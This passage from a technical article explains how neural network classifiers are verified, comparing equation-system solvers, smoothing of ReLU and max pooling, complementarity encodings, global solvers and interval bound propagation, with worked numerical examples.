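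The maximum of two values can be smoothed in the same way, as (a + b + √((a − b)² + ε²))/2, which is too high by at most ε/2. A four-value window needs two rounds of comparison, whose errors add up to at most ε. GAMS suggests values of ε from 0.01 down to 0.0001, and its advice on the absolute value warns that smaller values may slow the solver or stop it from converging. The reason is the high curvature at zero, where the second derivative of the smoothed ReLU is 1/(2ε), or 5,000 for ε = 0.0001.

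Log-sum-exp smooths the maximum of any number of values in one step. For k values and a sharpness β it is

(1/β) · ln(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₖ)).

The sum inside the logarithm is at least as large as its largest term and at most k times that term. The result is therefore never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most ln(k)/β. With four values and β = 100, the error is at most 0.014. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) presents this function alongside softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), which is the case of two values with one fixed at zero and β = 1. (Log-sum-exp also goes by the name softmax, but it is not the layer that produces class probabilities.)

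GAMS recommends keeping the argument of an exponential below 20 to 25, so a sharpness as high as β = 100 would limit the values in the pooling window to about 0.25.

A specification can be true of a smoothed network but false of the original. In the small network, smoothing changes h₁ + h₂ from |2x₁ + x₂ − 1.2| to √((2x₁ + x₂ − 1.2)² + ε²). With ε = 0.2, A's score is never below 0.2, so it always exceeds B's 0.1, even though the original network classifies a tenth of the wide box as B. If B's score is 0.001, ε = 0.002 is enough to make the strip of misclassified inputs disappear, and that is well within the range GAMS suggests.

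The error also grows with depth. Suppose the outputs of one layer are off by at most e. Let R be the largest sum of absolute weights entering any neuron in the next layer. The weighted sums there are off by at most R · e. The smoothed ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1, so it doesn't enlarge this error, but it adds up to ε/2 of its own. The new error is at most R · e + ε/2. For ε = 0.001 and R = 5 in every layer, including the equation for the margin, the bounds are:

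| Hidden layers | Error in the last hidden layer | Error in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.0030 | 0.0150 |
| 3 | 0.0155 | 0.0775 |
| 4 | 0.0780 | 0.3900 |
| 5 | 0.3905 | 1.9525 |

A proof about the original network requires subtracting the error in the margin from the smoothed network's smallest margin. Suppose that smallest margin is 0.0607, the gap in the three-cluster experiment of Grimm and colleagues, whose actual network used Swish and so needed no smoothing. With two hidden layers, the original margin would be at least 0.0457, and the proof would hold. With three, the subtraction gives a negative number, and the result is "unknown". These figures assume the worst case, in which all the errors add in the same direction. The true error is usually smaller, but a proof can't rely on that.

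Zhang and Xu have to control the same growth when they shrink a network by deleting neurons that contribute little. They replace each such neuron's contribution with an interval and multiply the interval's width by the absolute values of the weights leading to the next layer. They delete the neuron only if the resulting error stays below a chosen limit.

The weights multiply the errors. *EQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (2026), a complexity theory paper, applies log-sum-exp to trees that contain only maxima and averages. Neither operation enlarges the errors it receives, so the total error grows only in proportion to the depth of the tree. By the same argument, pooling layers do not enlarge the errors they receive.

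A network trained with a smooth activation from the start avoids this problem because the equations use the network's own activation function.

### Why jumps are different

Some networks contain discontinuous functions. A binarised network replaces values with their signs, and a network for inexpensive hardware may round its values to a few levels. The survey *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) lists smooth substitutes for such functions. One of them, StepPlus, replaces the step from 0 to 1 with (1 + x/√(x² + b))/2, which is also the derivative of squareplus. For b = 0.000001, its error is 0.15 at x = 0.001 and 0.45 at x = 0.0001. A smaller b confines these errors to a narrower range around zero but doesn't reduce the worst-case error.

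No continuous substitute for the step function has a worst-case error below 1/2. Let v be the substitute's value at the jump. Because the substitute is continuous, it stays close to v on both sides of the jump. The step is 0 just to the left and 1 just to the right, so the error is close to |v| on the left and |1 − v| on the right. These two numbers add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. For the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1, the same argument gives a worst-case error of at least 1.

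Rounding to whole numbers jumps by 1 halfway between consecutive whole numbers, so any continuous substitute also has a worst-case error of at least 1/2. The line y = x already achieves this minimum, since no number is more than 1/2 away from its rounded value. A smooth staircase function, however steep, therefore has no smaller worst-case error than not rounding at all.

If the box keeps a step's input on one side of the jump, the step is constant and causes no difficulty. If the input can cross the jump, the error to subtract is at least half the jump times the weight that follows, whatever the choice of b. With a large weight, this error can easily exceed the margin.

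Jumps also remove the guarantee that a lowest score exists. For example, a score that equals x + 2 for −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 and x for 0 < x ≤ 1 gets arbitrarily close to 0 but never reaches it, so there is no lowest-scoring input for a solver to find.

### How far the stated limitation holds

Convolution, average pooling and batch normalisation at inference satisfy every version of the requirement that the two papers give. Combining these layers with Swish, which Grimm and colleagues already use, produces a convolutional network in which every layer has a smooth closed formula. Their claim that the requirement limits the use of convolutional networks is therefore too broad.

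Some image networks use smooth activations. In *Symmetry-Aware Fully-Amortized Optimization with Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks*, Kuipers, Byrman and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small convolutional networks with tanh activations on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures, raising average accuracy from 37.9 to 50.3 per cent. That is far above guessing among ten classes but too low for practical use, so the result shows only that such networks can work. Matoba and colleagues report that newer image classifiers use less max pooling, so it is easier to do without than it once was.

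The claim is stronger for ready-made networks, which an engineer may have to verify as they are. Many use ReLU, and some use max pooling. Both have exact closed forms, so the stated requirement doesn't exclude them, but a solver that depends on derivatives may fail at their kinks. The engineer can use a solver that handles kinks, or smooth the network and subtract the resulting approximation error from the margin.

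The limitation applies fully to sign, rounding and other layers with jumps. GAMS recommends modelling such functions with binary variables, but the system of equations is then no longer purely continuous.

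## What happens when the equations describe an image classifier?

An image classifier built only from affine layers and tanh meets every version of the closed-form requirement. If activation functions were the only obstacle, a nonlinear solver should handle it about as well as it handled the braking assistant. Parker, Dowson and colleagues (2025) provide a test in *Nonlinear Optimization with GPU-Accelerated Neural Network Constraints*. They trained six MNIST digit classifiers, each at least 95 per cent accurate. Five use tanh, the largest uses sigmoid, and all end with softmax. The classifiers have between 167,000 and 274 million parameters, compared with 53 or 61 in the braking networks.

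They give the solver an image and a wrong digit, and ask for the smallest change to the image, measured as the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels, that makes the network assign that digit a probability of at least 60 per cent. This task differs slightly from interval-based verification, but the same equations represent the network in both, so the running times are a fair indication of the difficulty the equation-system method would face.

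### Exposing or hiding the neurons

Parker and colleagues wrote each network in two ways. The full-space formulation, which Grimm and colleagues also use, has two equations per neuron. The reduced-space formulation has a single equation, y = NN(x), and leaves the hidden neurons out of the problem given to the solver. To get the network's output or derivatives for an image, the solver calls PyTorch, a standard neural network library, which can compute them on a graphics processor (GPU).

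| Parameters | Full-space | Reduced-space with GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 167,000 | 19 s | 2 s |
| 1 million | 348 s | 4 s |
| 5 million | 11,536 s | 5 s |
| 18 million | no solution in 5 hours | 12 s |
| 70 million | not listed | 8 s |
| 274 million | not listed | 3 s |

Between the first row and the third, the network grows 30-fold and the full-space time grows 600-fold, to more than three hours. The solver, IPOPT, improves a trial point in steps, and at each step it solves a system of linear equations with one row for every variable and every constraint. For the network with 5 million parameters, the system has about 23,000 rows and its matrix has about one non-zero entry per weight. IPOPT's own work took over 99 per cent of the time, and Parker and colleagues assume that most of this went into factorising the matrix. The number of steps also rose, from 290 to 2,110.

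The reduced-space formulation has about 2,000 variables and 805 constraints however large the network is. The largest network took less time than the one with 18 million parameters because it needed 28 steps instead of 149. The same team had already met this bottleneck on a power-grid problem, in *Formulations and scalability of neural network surrogates in nonlinear optimization problems* (Parker, Dowson and colleagues, 2024). They also tried writing the whole network out as one long formula, but this shifted the difficulty to the modelling software. Only the approach that hid the network behind function calls scaled to 590 million parameters.

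All six digit classifiers appear to be fully connected. Convolutional networks have fewer weights but would not necessarily be easier to verify, because the matrix needs an entry for each connection, even when many connections share a weight. The convolution with 64 channels of 32 × 32 values from the previous section has only 36,864 weights, but each of its 65,536 outputs depends on up to 576 inputs. This one layer therefore has almost 38 million connections, about twice as many as the whole network on which the full-space formulation failed.

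A local solver can work with the neurons hidden because it needs only values and derivatives, which PyTorch supplies. A global solver needs the formulas themselves, because it derives its guaranteed bounds from them. Parker and colleagues therefore describe their fast formulation, which hides the neurons, as unsuitable for global optimisation. This difference also affects how to read the closed-form requirement of Grimm and colleagues. A closed form for the whole network is valuable when a global solver uses it. A local solver can work without one, and supplying one doesn't turn its answer into a proof.

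The results contain a sign of local minima. For the network with 5 million parameters, the smallest change reported to fool it was 6.1 in the full-space run and 5.9 in the reduced-space run. Both runs solve the same problem, so 6.1 can't be the minimum, and it would be wrong to treat it as a guarantee that all smaller changes are harmless.

### What a local minimum proves

Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, and its margin is 1.5 − ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(−x). The margin falls from 1.5 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 1 and to −0.5 at x = −1. A local solver that minimizes the margin starting from x = 0.2 moves right and stops at x = 1, where it returns 0.5. If it starts from x = −0.2, it moves left and returns −0.5.

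The negative result is conclusive because x = −1 is a counterexample even if a lower margin exists elsewhere. The positive result means only that the solver found nothing worse while descending from 0.2, so it proves no more than an ordinary test would.

### ReLU as a complementarity constraint

The networks of Parker and colleagues are smooth, but most image classifiers that an engineer has to verify use ReLU. Instead of the square root in mReLU, whose derivative is undefined at zero, one can describe ReLU by conditions that contain only sums and products. If t is the neuron's input and y its output, the conditions are:

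- y ≥ 0
- y − t ≥ 0
- y(y − t) = 0

The last condition, a complementarity constraint, forces y to be either 0 or t. The inequalities rule out the wrong value, so the encoding is exact. For t = 3, y = 0 would violate the second condition, so y must be 3. For t = −2, y = −2 would violate the first, so y must be 0. Max pooling can be encoded the same way. For a window with values a and b, the conditions are y ≥ a, y ≥ b and (y − a)(y − b) = 0.

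The kink remains, however. When t is zero, both factors are zero, and the regularity conditions behind the usual optimality tests can fail. Solvers also tend to work better with a little slack, and Li and colleagues allow the product to be as large as a tolerance between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵. They report that this shifts their bounds by less than 10⁻⁵. A single neuron can be further off, though. If t = 0 and the product may reach 10⁻⁵, y can be as large as 0.003. The safe course is to run the real network on the input the solver finds and use the resulting margin.

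Small errors in such an encoding can produce false proofs. Li and colleagues give a worked example with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons that receive 2x − 1 and 0.5 − x, and the output ReLU(2x − 1) − 2·ReLU(0.5 − x) + 0.1. Their main text correctly writes each neuron's input as its output minus a non-negative remainder, but the example uses a plus sign instead. With the plus sign, no neuron can receive a negative input, so the only x that satisfies the system is 0.5, where the output is 0.1. The true minimum is −2.9, at x = −1.

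### Thirty small networks

GAMS's *Speed vs. Guarantees* (2025) compares this encoding with an exact one. GAMS sells optimisation software and was testing its own products, but it published the results for every network. The 30 MNIST classifiers have one to five hidden layers of 10 to 60 ReLU neurons. The solvers minimised the correct digit's margin over the runner-up when every pixel of one fixed image could change by up to 0.1. The exact solver used a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU and had a limit of 4,000 seconds. The local solver, CONOPT, used complementarity constraints.

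CONOPT took a median of 0.23 seconds and at most 1.7 seconds. The exact solver took a median of 12 seconds and timed out on seven networks, all with at least three hidden layers. The largest network tested had only 300 hidden neurons.

The two solvers agreed on the sign of the margin for 26 of the 30 networks. In three of the other cases, the exact solver timed out with a positive value, while CONOPT found an attack. These positive values can't be lower bounds on the margin, although GAMS reports them as bounds, because inputs with a negative margin exist. They must be the margins at the best points the exact solver had reached when it stopped, so they give no more of a guarantee than a local solver's result does.

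In the remaining case, a network with four layers of 40 neurons, CONOPT stopped at a margin of +5.49. That would suggest the network was robust, but the exact solver had found an attack with a margin of −1.96.

CONOPT made one error in 30, but the test contained few chances to make it. The two solvers' combined results show that attacks existed for 27 of the 30 networks. CONOPT returned a positive margin only four times, and one of the four was wrong. Two of the other three were too high. For the smallest network, with ten hidden neurons, it stopped at 5.09, although the true minimum was 3.89.

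GAMS recommends restarting the local solver from many points spread evenly over the allowed changes. On the network with the false verdict, the second start found an attack and the fifth reached a margin of −1.96, all in under five seconds. Restarts are therefore a good way to look for counterexamples. But even if a thousand starts all end at positive margins, they give only upper bounds on the smallest margin, and GAMS advises switching to the exact model when someone needs a certificate.

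### Closing the gap from both sides

Li and colleagues' verifier, E-Globe, finds upper bounds with complementarity constraints and IPOPT, and gets the missing certified lower bounds from β-CROWN, which encloses the network between linear functions. If neither bound settles whether the specification holds, E-Globe uses branch and bound. It picks an unstable neuron, a ReLU whose input interval contains zero, and splits the problem into one case where the input is negative and one where it isn't. It then bounds both cases and further splits any that remain unsettled.

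Each split also helps the local solver by replacing a complementarity constraint with linear conditions, and the solver starts from its previous solution, which made it two to five times faster in a representative case. The solution shows which piece of each ReLU applies near the lowest margin found so far, and E-Globe uses this pattern to choose the next neuron to split.

For ten MNIST images and a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, Li and colleagues measured how far each bound was from the true minimum, which they had from an exact solver:

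| Method | Average error, pixels ±0.01 | Average error, pixels ±0.1 | Average time, pixels ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound from the local solver | 0.0004 | 0.43 | 1.4 s |
| Best lower bound without splitting | 0.47 | 35.5 | 0.1 s |

The exact solver took 161 seconds on average for the larger changes. The local solver came much closer to the true minimum than the certified bounds did, which is encouraging for finding counterexamples. It doesn't help prove a specification, because a proof has to rely on the certified bounds, and their error was 35.5.

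They also tested 100 CIFAR-10 images on a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and an accuracy of 57 per cent. With pixel changes of up to 0.03, the local solver's average error was 0.003, compared with 0.204 for a standard adversarial attack, although the attack took only about 0.002 seconds. The exact solver's time grew almost exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, and many runs hit the 2,500-second limit. The local solver finished within 30 seconds when there were fewer than about 180 unstable neurons.

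The local solver does so well because fixing the piece of each ReLU leaves a linear program, in which every local minimum is global. If no ReLU is exactly at its kink, the solver has therefore found the lowest margin for that combination of pieces. In these experiments, there were usually fewer than five neurons at or very near the kink, and never more than ten. Another combination may still have a lower margin.

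Li and colleagues examine one hard image that took the exact solver over 2,000 seconds. The upper bound was close to the true minimum almost from the start, and the gap shrank mainly because splitting raised the lower bound. The speed-up over the exact solver depends on how large a gap the user accepts, and they tested tolerances from 0.01 to 1. A tolerance of 1 is of little use if the margin is 0.5, since the lower bound may still be negative when the search stops. E-Globe would leave such a case undecided, so Li and colleagues class the method as incomplete.

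### Global solvers and convex estimators

A global solver produces its own lower bounds, usually by spatial branch and bound. It keeps a list of boxes, starting with the original one, and computes a guaranteed lower bound on the margin for each. It also records the lowest margin found at any actual input. It discards every box whose lower bound is above that value, cuts the others in two and repeats, until the remaining lower bounds are within a small tolerance of the lowest margin found.

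To bound the network's output over a box of inputs, the solver can replace the network with a convex under-estimator, a bowl-shaped function that never lies above the real one. Any local minimum of a convex function is also its global minimum, so a local solver can find the under-estimator's true minimum, which is a valid lower bound for the network. McCormick relaxations build under-estimators for long formulas by combining those of simple operations. Each under-estimator is paired with a concave over-estimator, which never lies below the function, because multiplying by a negative weight turns one into the other.

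The tanh curve bends upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. On an interval that contains zero, the tightest convex under-estimator usually follows the curve on the left, then leaves it along a straight line to the right-hand end. At zero, that line is 0.055 below the curve for the interval from −1 to 1, and 0.32 below it for the interval from −3 to 3. Splitting boxes eventually closes the gap because smaller boxes give tighter estimators.

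In *Global Deterministic Optimization with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded*, Schweidtmann and Mitsos (2018) applied this to tanh networks. As in a reduced-space formulation, they did not branch on the neurons, but they kept the formulas to pass the estimators through the network. For a network with two inputs and 47 hidden neurons, this cut the number of variables from 101 to 2 and the time from 84 seconds to 0.44 seconds.

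They also ran the commercial global solver BARON, which then had no built-in tanh, with four formulas that are all equal to tanh. The results show that having a closed form is not enough:

| Formula for tanh(x) | BARON's time |
|---|---|
| 1 − 2/(e²ˣ + 1) | 21 s |
| (e²ˣ − 1)/(e²ˣ + 1) | 387 s |
| (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ) | 1,727 s |
| (1 − e⁻²ˣ)/(1 + e⁻²ˣ) | unfinished after 100,000 s |

One likely reason is that x appears once in the first formula and at least twice in the others. For x between −1 and 1, tanh lies between −0.76 and 0.76, and interval arithmetic on the first formula gives exactly this range. In the last formula, the numerator lies between −6.39 and 0.86 and the denominator between 1.14 and 8.39. Dividing these ranges as if they were independent gives −5.63 to 0.76. Treating related quantities as independent also made the separate scores of the braking network overlap. Repetition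 can't be the whole explanation, because BARON could solve a different problem in time only with the second formula.

Schweidtmann and Mitsos's solver crashed in several runs because loose estimates pushed the exponential beyond the largest number the computer can represent. Such an overflow was also one possible cause of the infinite scores for Iris.

Their method handled a single hidden layer of up to 700 neurons in under ten seconds. But with 20 neurons per layer, the time grew roughly exponentially as the number of hidden layers increased from one to six. A model of a chemical plant with 14 small networks and five free inputs was still unsolved after 100,000 seconds. None of their problems had more than five inputs.

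Newer methods have improved on this without removing the limit. Zha, Villanueva and colleagues (2026) write in *Relaxation via Separable Estimators* that, with the standard technique, problems containing networks "quickly become intractable to global optimality" as layers and neurons are added. Estimators weaken as they pass through many intermediate steps. Their own estimators are sums of single-variable functions, which can follow bends that a convex function has to cut across. In their tests, including those on networks, these estimators were consistently tighter than McCormick relaxations but took longer to compute.

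Parker and colleagues suggested combining global solvers with the linear bounds that network verifiers use. In *GEAR*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a global solver around such bounds, which a GPU can compute for thousands of boxes at once. It solved 421 of 505 nonlinear problems within 180 seconds each, compared with 401 for the commercial solver Gurobi. There were 16 problems that none of the six rival solvers could certify, all containing exponentials, logarithms or trigonometric functions. This is promising for networks with Swish or tanh, but the benchmark consists of general optimisation problems, and Zhou and colleagues say their approach helps at low and moderate dimension rather than on large structured models.

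Network verifiers can also be used directly as global solvers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how to minimise a function over a box with the verifier α,β-CROWN. A small gap between the function's value at the best input found and the lowest remaining bound certifies the answer. This certificate still depends on the computer's arithmetic, so JET, the solver proposed in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, accounts for floating-point rounding in its interval calculations.

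### Cutting a box with 784 sides

Grimm and colleagues got their proof for the braking assistant to work by splitting the box into three along the distance axis. Global solvers also split the box when they branch on inputs. Of all the parts of the method, splitting loses the most effectiveness when the inputs are images.

Halving one input's interval doubles the number of boxes, so halving all 784 intervals of an MNIST image in the first round of cuts gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶. No computer could list them, let alone run a solver on each.

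A solver doesn't have to cut every axis. It can cut one at a time and discard the parts it has settled, but each cut achieves little. If a neuron adds up all 784 pixels with equal weights, and each pixel varies over an interval of the same width, then each pixel contributes 1/784 of the width of the neuron's input interval. Halving one pixel's interval therefore narrows the neuron's interval by only 0.064 per cent. Narrowing it by 10 per cent throughout the original box requires halving the intervals of 157 pixels, which produces about 10⁴⁷ boxes. The braking example, by contrast, had only two inputs, and a cut along the distance axis acted on one of them.

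Real weights aren't equal, so some cuts tighten the bounds more than others, and if the specification lets only a few pixels vary, there are only a few axes to cut. If every pixel may change, cutting the inputs won't work unless the bounds are already nearly good enough. This is one reason to split on neurons instead, as E-Globe does. Its MNIST network has 100 ReLUs, and only the unstable ones need splitting. If all 100 were unstable, there would be up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, so the lower bounds must settle almost all of them before the search has to check them individually.

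## How do intervals pass through convolution, ReLU and max pooling?

A search that splits on neurons may have to bound thousands of cases, so each bound must be quick to compute. The sound method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal and colleagues use to carry a lower and an upper bound from layer to layer. It requires no solver or system of equations, only a rule for each type of layer that turns input intervals into output intervals containing every value the layer can produce from them.

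### Convolution and other affine layers

The rule for affine layers is simplest if we write each interval as a centre and a radius. The interval from 0.4 to 0.6, for example, has centre 0.5 and radius 0.1. For a layer Wx + b:

- new centre = W · old centre + b
- new radius = |W| · old radius

Here |W| is the weight matrix with all minus signs removed. An input with radius r and weight w can move the output by at most |w| · r in either direction, and in the worst case every input moves it in the same direction. The inputs in a box vary independently, so this worst case can occur, and the interval for each output is exact.

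Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, give an equivalent rule that computes the lower bound by multiplying each positive weight by the lower end of its input interval and each negative weight by the upper end. Gowal and colleagues prefer centres and radii because that form takes two matrix multiplications instead of four. For a convolution, the software slides the kernel (the small grid of weights) over the centres and the kernel of absolute weights over the radii, so it never has to write out the large matrix that represents the convolution.

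As an example, take a 3×3 image whose pixels are known to within ±0.1, with these centres:

- top row: 0.5, 0.2, 0.7
- middle row: 0.3, 0.9, 0.4
- bottom row: 0.6, 0.1, 0.8

The 2×2 kernel has weights 1 and −1 in its top row and 0 and 1 in its bottom row, and there is no bias. Every output therefore has radius (1 + 1 + 0 + 1) × 0.1 = 0.3.

| Output | Centre | After convolution | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
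| top left | 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.5 | 0.9 to 1.5 |
| top right | 0.2 − 0.7 + 0.4 = −0.1 | −0.4 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| bottom left | 0.3 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.5 | −0.8 to −0.2 | exactly 0 |
| bottom right | 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 1.0 to 1.6 |

Batch normalisation at inference is also affine, so the same rule covers it. The only complication is that a negative scale swaps the two ends of the interval. If the layer computes −4x + 4.7 and x lies between 1.0 and 1.6, the lower end maps to 0.7 and the upper end to −1.7, so the output interval runs from −1.7 to 0.7. *SHIELD* (Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) describes this swap but computes the mean and variance from the current lower and upper bounds, which suits training. A verifier has to use the constants stored in the finished network, or it will bound a different function.

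### Activations

ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease, so the lowest input gives the lowest output and the highest input gives the highest. Applying the activation to both ends of the input interval therefore gives the output interval, as in the last column of the table. Only the top-right neuron is unstable, since the other three ReLUs each stay on one linear piece for every image in the box.

Swish falls and then rises, so bounding it can require its minimum as well as its values at the two ends of the input interval. *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (Meyer, 2021) gives the turning point as −1.2785, where Swish is about −0.28. If the interval contains that point, the lower bound is −0.28. Otherwise the two ends are enough. For inputs from −3 to −0.5, the ends alone would give outputs from −0.19 to −0.14, and a verifier using those bounds could report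 a false proof. The correct output interval is −0.28 to −0.14.

The same approach works for any continuous activation with a few known turning points, because on a closed interval such a function reaches its extremes either at an endpoint or at a turning point. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023) also use it for sine and cosine in *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy*.

### Pooling

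For max pooling, the new lower bound is the largest lower bound in the window, and the new upper bound is the largest upper bound. In the example, the pooled value lies between 1.0 and 1.6. Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions*, state that this is the smallest possible interval for the maximum of any number of values, each free to vary within its own interval. The result also cannot be wider than the widest interval in the window.

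Average pooling takes the mean of the lower bounds and the mean of the upper bounds, which here gives 0.475 to 0.825. Krukowski and colleagues recommend it over max pooling because its bounds are often tighter and more stable. Max pooling is sometimes tighter, though. If one value in a four-value window is exactly 2 and the other three range from 0 to 1, the maximum is 2, while the mean ranges from 0.5 to 1.25.

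None of these rules requires a layer to have a single formula or uses a derivative while it runs. The kinks in ReLU and max pooling, which can stop a derivative-based solver, have no effect on IBP, and even sign and rounding have interval rules. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) still uses the affine and activation rules in the form Gowal and colleagues gave in 2018. The rules are also fast. Meyer's implementation bounded an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 256 neurons in 0.025 seconds on a laptop.

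### The dependency problem

The bounds are valid but can be very loose, because interval arithmetic treats the two sides of every operation as independent, even when they are the same quantity. This is called the dependency problem. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but interval subtraction calculates a lower bound of 0 − 1 and an upper bound of 1 − 0, giving a range of −1 to 1.

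The bounds that interval arithmetic gives depend on how a formula is written. Harapanahalli and colleagues compare (x + 1)² with x² + 2x + 1 for x between −1 and 1. The first form gives 0 to 4, which is exact. The second gives −1 to 4, because interval arithmetic adds the lowest value of x², which occurs at x = 0, to the lowest value of 2x, which occurs at x = −1.

In a network, the dependency arises because neurons share inputs. In the 3×3 example, the centre pixel has weight 1 in both the top-left and bottom-right outputs. If a neuron in the next layer subtracts the bottom-right output from the top-left one, the centre pixel cancels, and the true range is −0.5 to 0.3. At that stage IBP has only the two outputs' intervals, each of radius 0.3, so it adds the radii and returns −0.7 to 0.5.

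The small network with classes A and B has a similar problem. When both inputs range from 0 to 1, h₁ ranges from 0 to 1.8 and h₂ from 0 to 1.2, so IBP gives 3.0 as the upper bound on their sum. But the two neurons are never positive at the same input, so the true maximum is 1.8.

These losses can multiply with depth. Suppose two neurons compute x + y and x − y, and the next layer recovers x as half their sum and y as half their difference. If x and y range from −1 to 1, IBP gives both neurons the interval −2 to 2, and gives the recovered x and y the same interval, which is twice as wide as it should be. Each further pair of layers doubles the width again, so after ten pairs the intervals are 1,024 times too wide. Merging such layers into a single affine map, as Gowal and colleagues do with the last layer and the specification, would avoid this, but an activation between the layers normally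 prevents merging. Le and colleagues note that IBP bounds often become vacuous on deep networks. But much depends on the weights, and training can produce weights that keep the intervals narrow.

### Why a closed form can make the bounds worse

For interval arithmetic, the closed form (√(x²) + x)/2 that Grimm and colleagues use for ReLU is a step backwards, because x now appears twice. With x between −1 and 1, the evaluation goes as follows:

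- x² lies between 0 and 1
- √(x²) lies between 0 and 1
- √(x²) + x lies between −1 and 2
- half of that lies between −0.5 and 1

The true range of ReLU is 0 to 1, which is what the endpoint rule gives. (Software that computes x² as x times x does even worse. It gets −1 to 1 for the square and then has to take the root of a possibly negative number.)

The closed form for the maximum, (a + b + √((a − b)²))/2, has the same weakness. If a and b both lie between 0 and 1, then a + b lies between 0 and 2 and the root between 0 and 1, so the formula gives an interval from 0 to 1.5. A pooling window of four values needs a second round of comparison, which raises the upper bound to 2.25.

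| Function | Inputs | Closed form, term by term | Direct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | −1 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| ReLU | −2 to −1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | exactly 0 |
| max(a, b) | both 0 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 1 |
| max(a, b) | a from 2 to 3, b from 0 to 1 | 1.5 to 3.5 | 2 to 3 |
| Largest of four | all 0 to 1 | 0 to 2.25 | 0 to 1 |
| Swish | −3 to −0.5 | −1.13 to −0.02 | −0.28 to −0.14 |

The second row is perhaps the most damaging for a large network. A ReLU whose input is always negative outputs exactly 0, so verification should be able to ignore it, but the closed form gives it an output interval as wide as its input interval. Similarly, in the fourth row, a is always the larger value, so the maximum is a, but the formula still doubles the width.

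A global solver that bounds the closed form in this way would have to split boxes to make up the difference, unless it detects the pattern and applies the direct rule. The closed-form requirement therefore comes from the choice of solver, since interval methods don't need it and work better without it.

The dependency problem also affects the max rule. The absolute value of x equals max(x, −x). For x between −1 and 1, both arguments range from −1 to 1, so the rule gives −1 to 1, although the absolute value is never negative. The values in a pooling window usually depend on some of the same pixels, so the output interval can be too wide even when the rule for each step is exact.

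### Bounding the slope as well

Mixed monotonicity is one way to keep track of shared inputs, by bounding how fast the output changes with each of them. Meyer used it in 2021 for any Lipschitz-continuous activation, meaning one whose slope stays within fixed limits.

The method first computes an interval for the slope of the output with respect to each input. If the slope can't change sign, the output always rises or always falls with that input, so its extremes are at the ends of the input interval. If the slope can have either sign, the method uses the sign of the slope interval's centre to choose the end for each bound. It then widens the result on both sides by the steepest slope of the opposite sign times the width of the input interval.

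For x − x, the slope is 1 − 1 = 0, so the method returns exactly 0. In the 3×3 example, it finds the true range of −0.5 to 0.3 for the difference between the two outputs, because the slope with respect to the centre pixel also cancels.

Meyer's method can give looser bounds than the turning-point rule for a single Swish neuron. With inputs from −2 to 1, the slope lies between about −0.09 and 0.93, so the method treats Swish as increasing. It takes the values at the ends, −0.24 and 0.73, and widens them by 0.09 × 3 to get −0.51 to 1.00, whereas the true range is −0.28 to 0.73. The benefit comes from bounding several layers together. But slope intervals get looser as they pass through more layers, and nobody can tell in advance where to cut the network, so Meyer bounds every run of consecutive layers and keeps the overlap of the results. A network with L layers has L(L + 1)/2 such runs, or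 21 for six layers.

To add an activation, a user supplies the function, its derivative, and the points where the derivative is lowest and highest. For Swish, these points are −2.3994 and 2.3994. The step function does not qualify because it is discontinuous.

Meyer compared the method with IBP on 250 MNIST images with pixel changes of up to 0.03, using ReLU networks with two, four or six hidden layers of 256 neurons. The new bounds were 10 to 1,000 times tighter than those of IBP, but took 15 to 69 seconds per image, compared with 0.012 to 0.025 seconds for IBP. On 10,000 small random networks, the new bounds were strictly tighter in 71 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the activation. On 1,000 larger random networks, with 500 to 1,000 inputs and five to ten layers, they were never noticeably tighter and took about 2,000 times as long to compute.

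### Running the intervals backwards

IBP only works forwards, from the pixels to the margin. JET, the solver Yi-Nung Tsao and Pierre Talbot present in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, also passes information backwards from the specification. It starts from much the same neuron equations as Grimm and colleagues, but writes ReLU directly as max(0, x) and gives every variable an interval. As in the inverse logic of Tollner and colleagues, it adds the negation of the specification, here that some margin is zero or negative. The specification is proved if this leaves some variable with no possible value.

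Each equation can narrow every variable in it. From x = y + z, for example, JET narrows x using y + z, y using x − z, and z using x − y. Suppose it examines the small network with both inputs between 0 and 1. A counterexample would need h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.1, which narrows the inputs as follows:

- Neither ReLU can be negative, so h₁ and h₂ are each at most 0.1.
- From h₁ ≤ 0.1 it follows that 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.3, and so x₁ ≤ 0.65.
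- From h₂ ≤ 0.1 it follows that 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.1. Since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ ≥ 0.05.

This removes 40 per cent of the box without any splitting. JET then runs the network on the midpoint of what is left, (0.35, 0.5). The margin there is −0.1, so JET has found a counterexample. The midpoint of the original box is not a counterexample, because its margin is 0.2.

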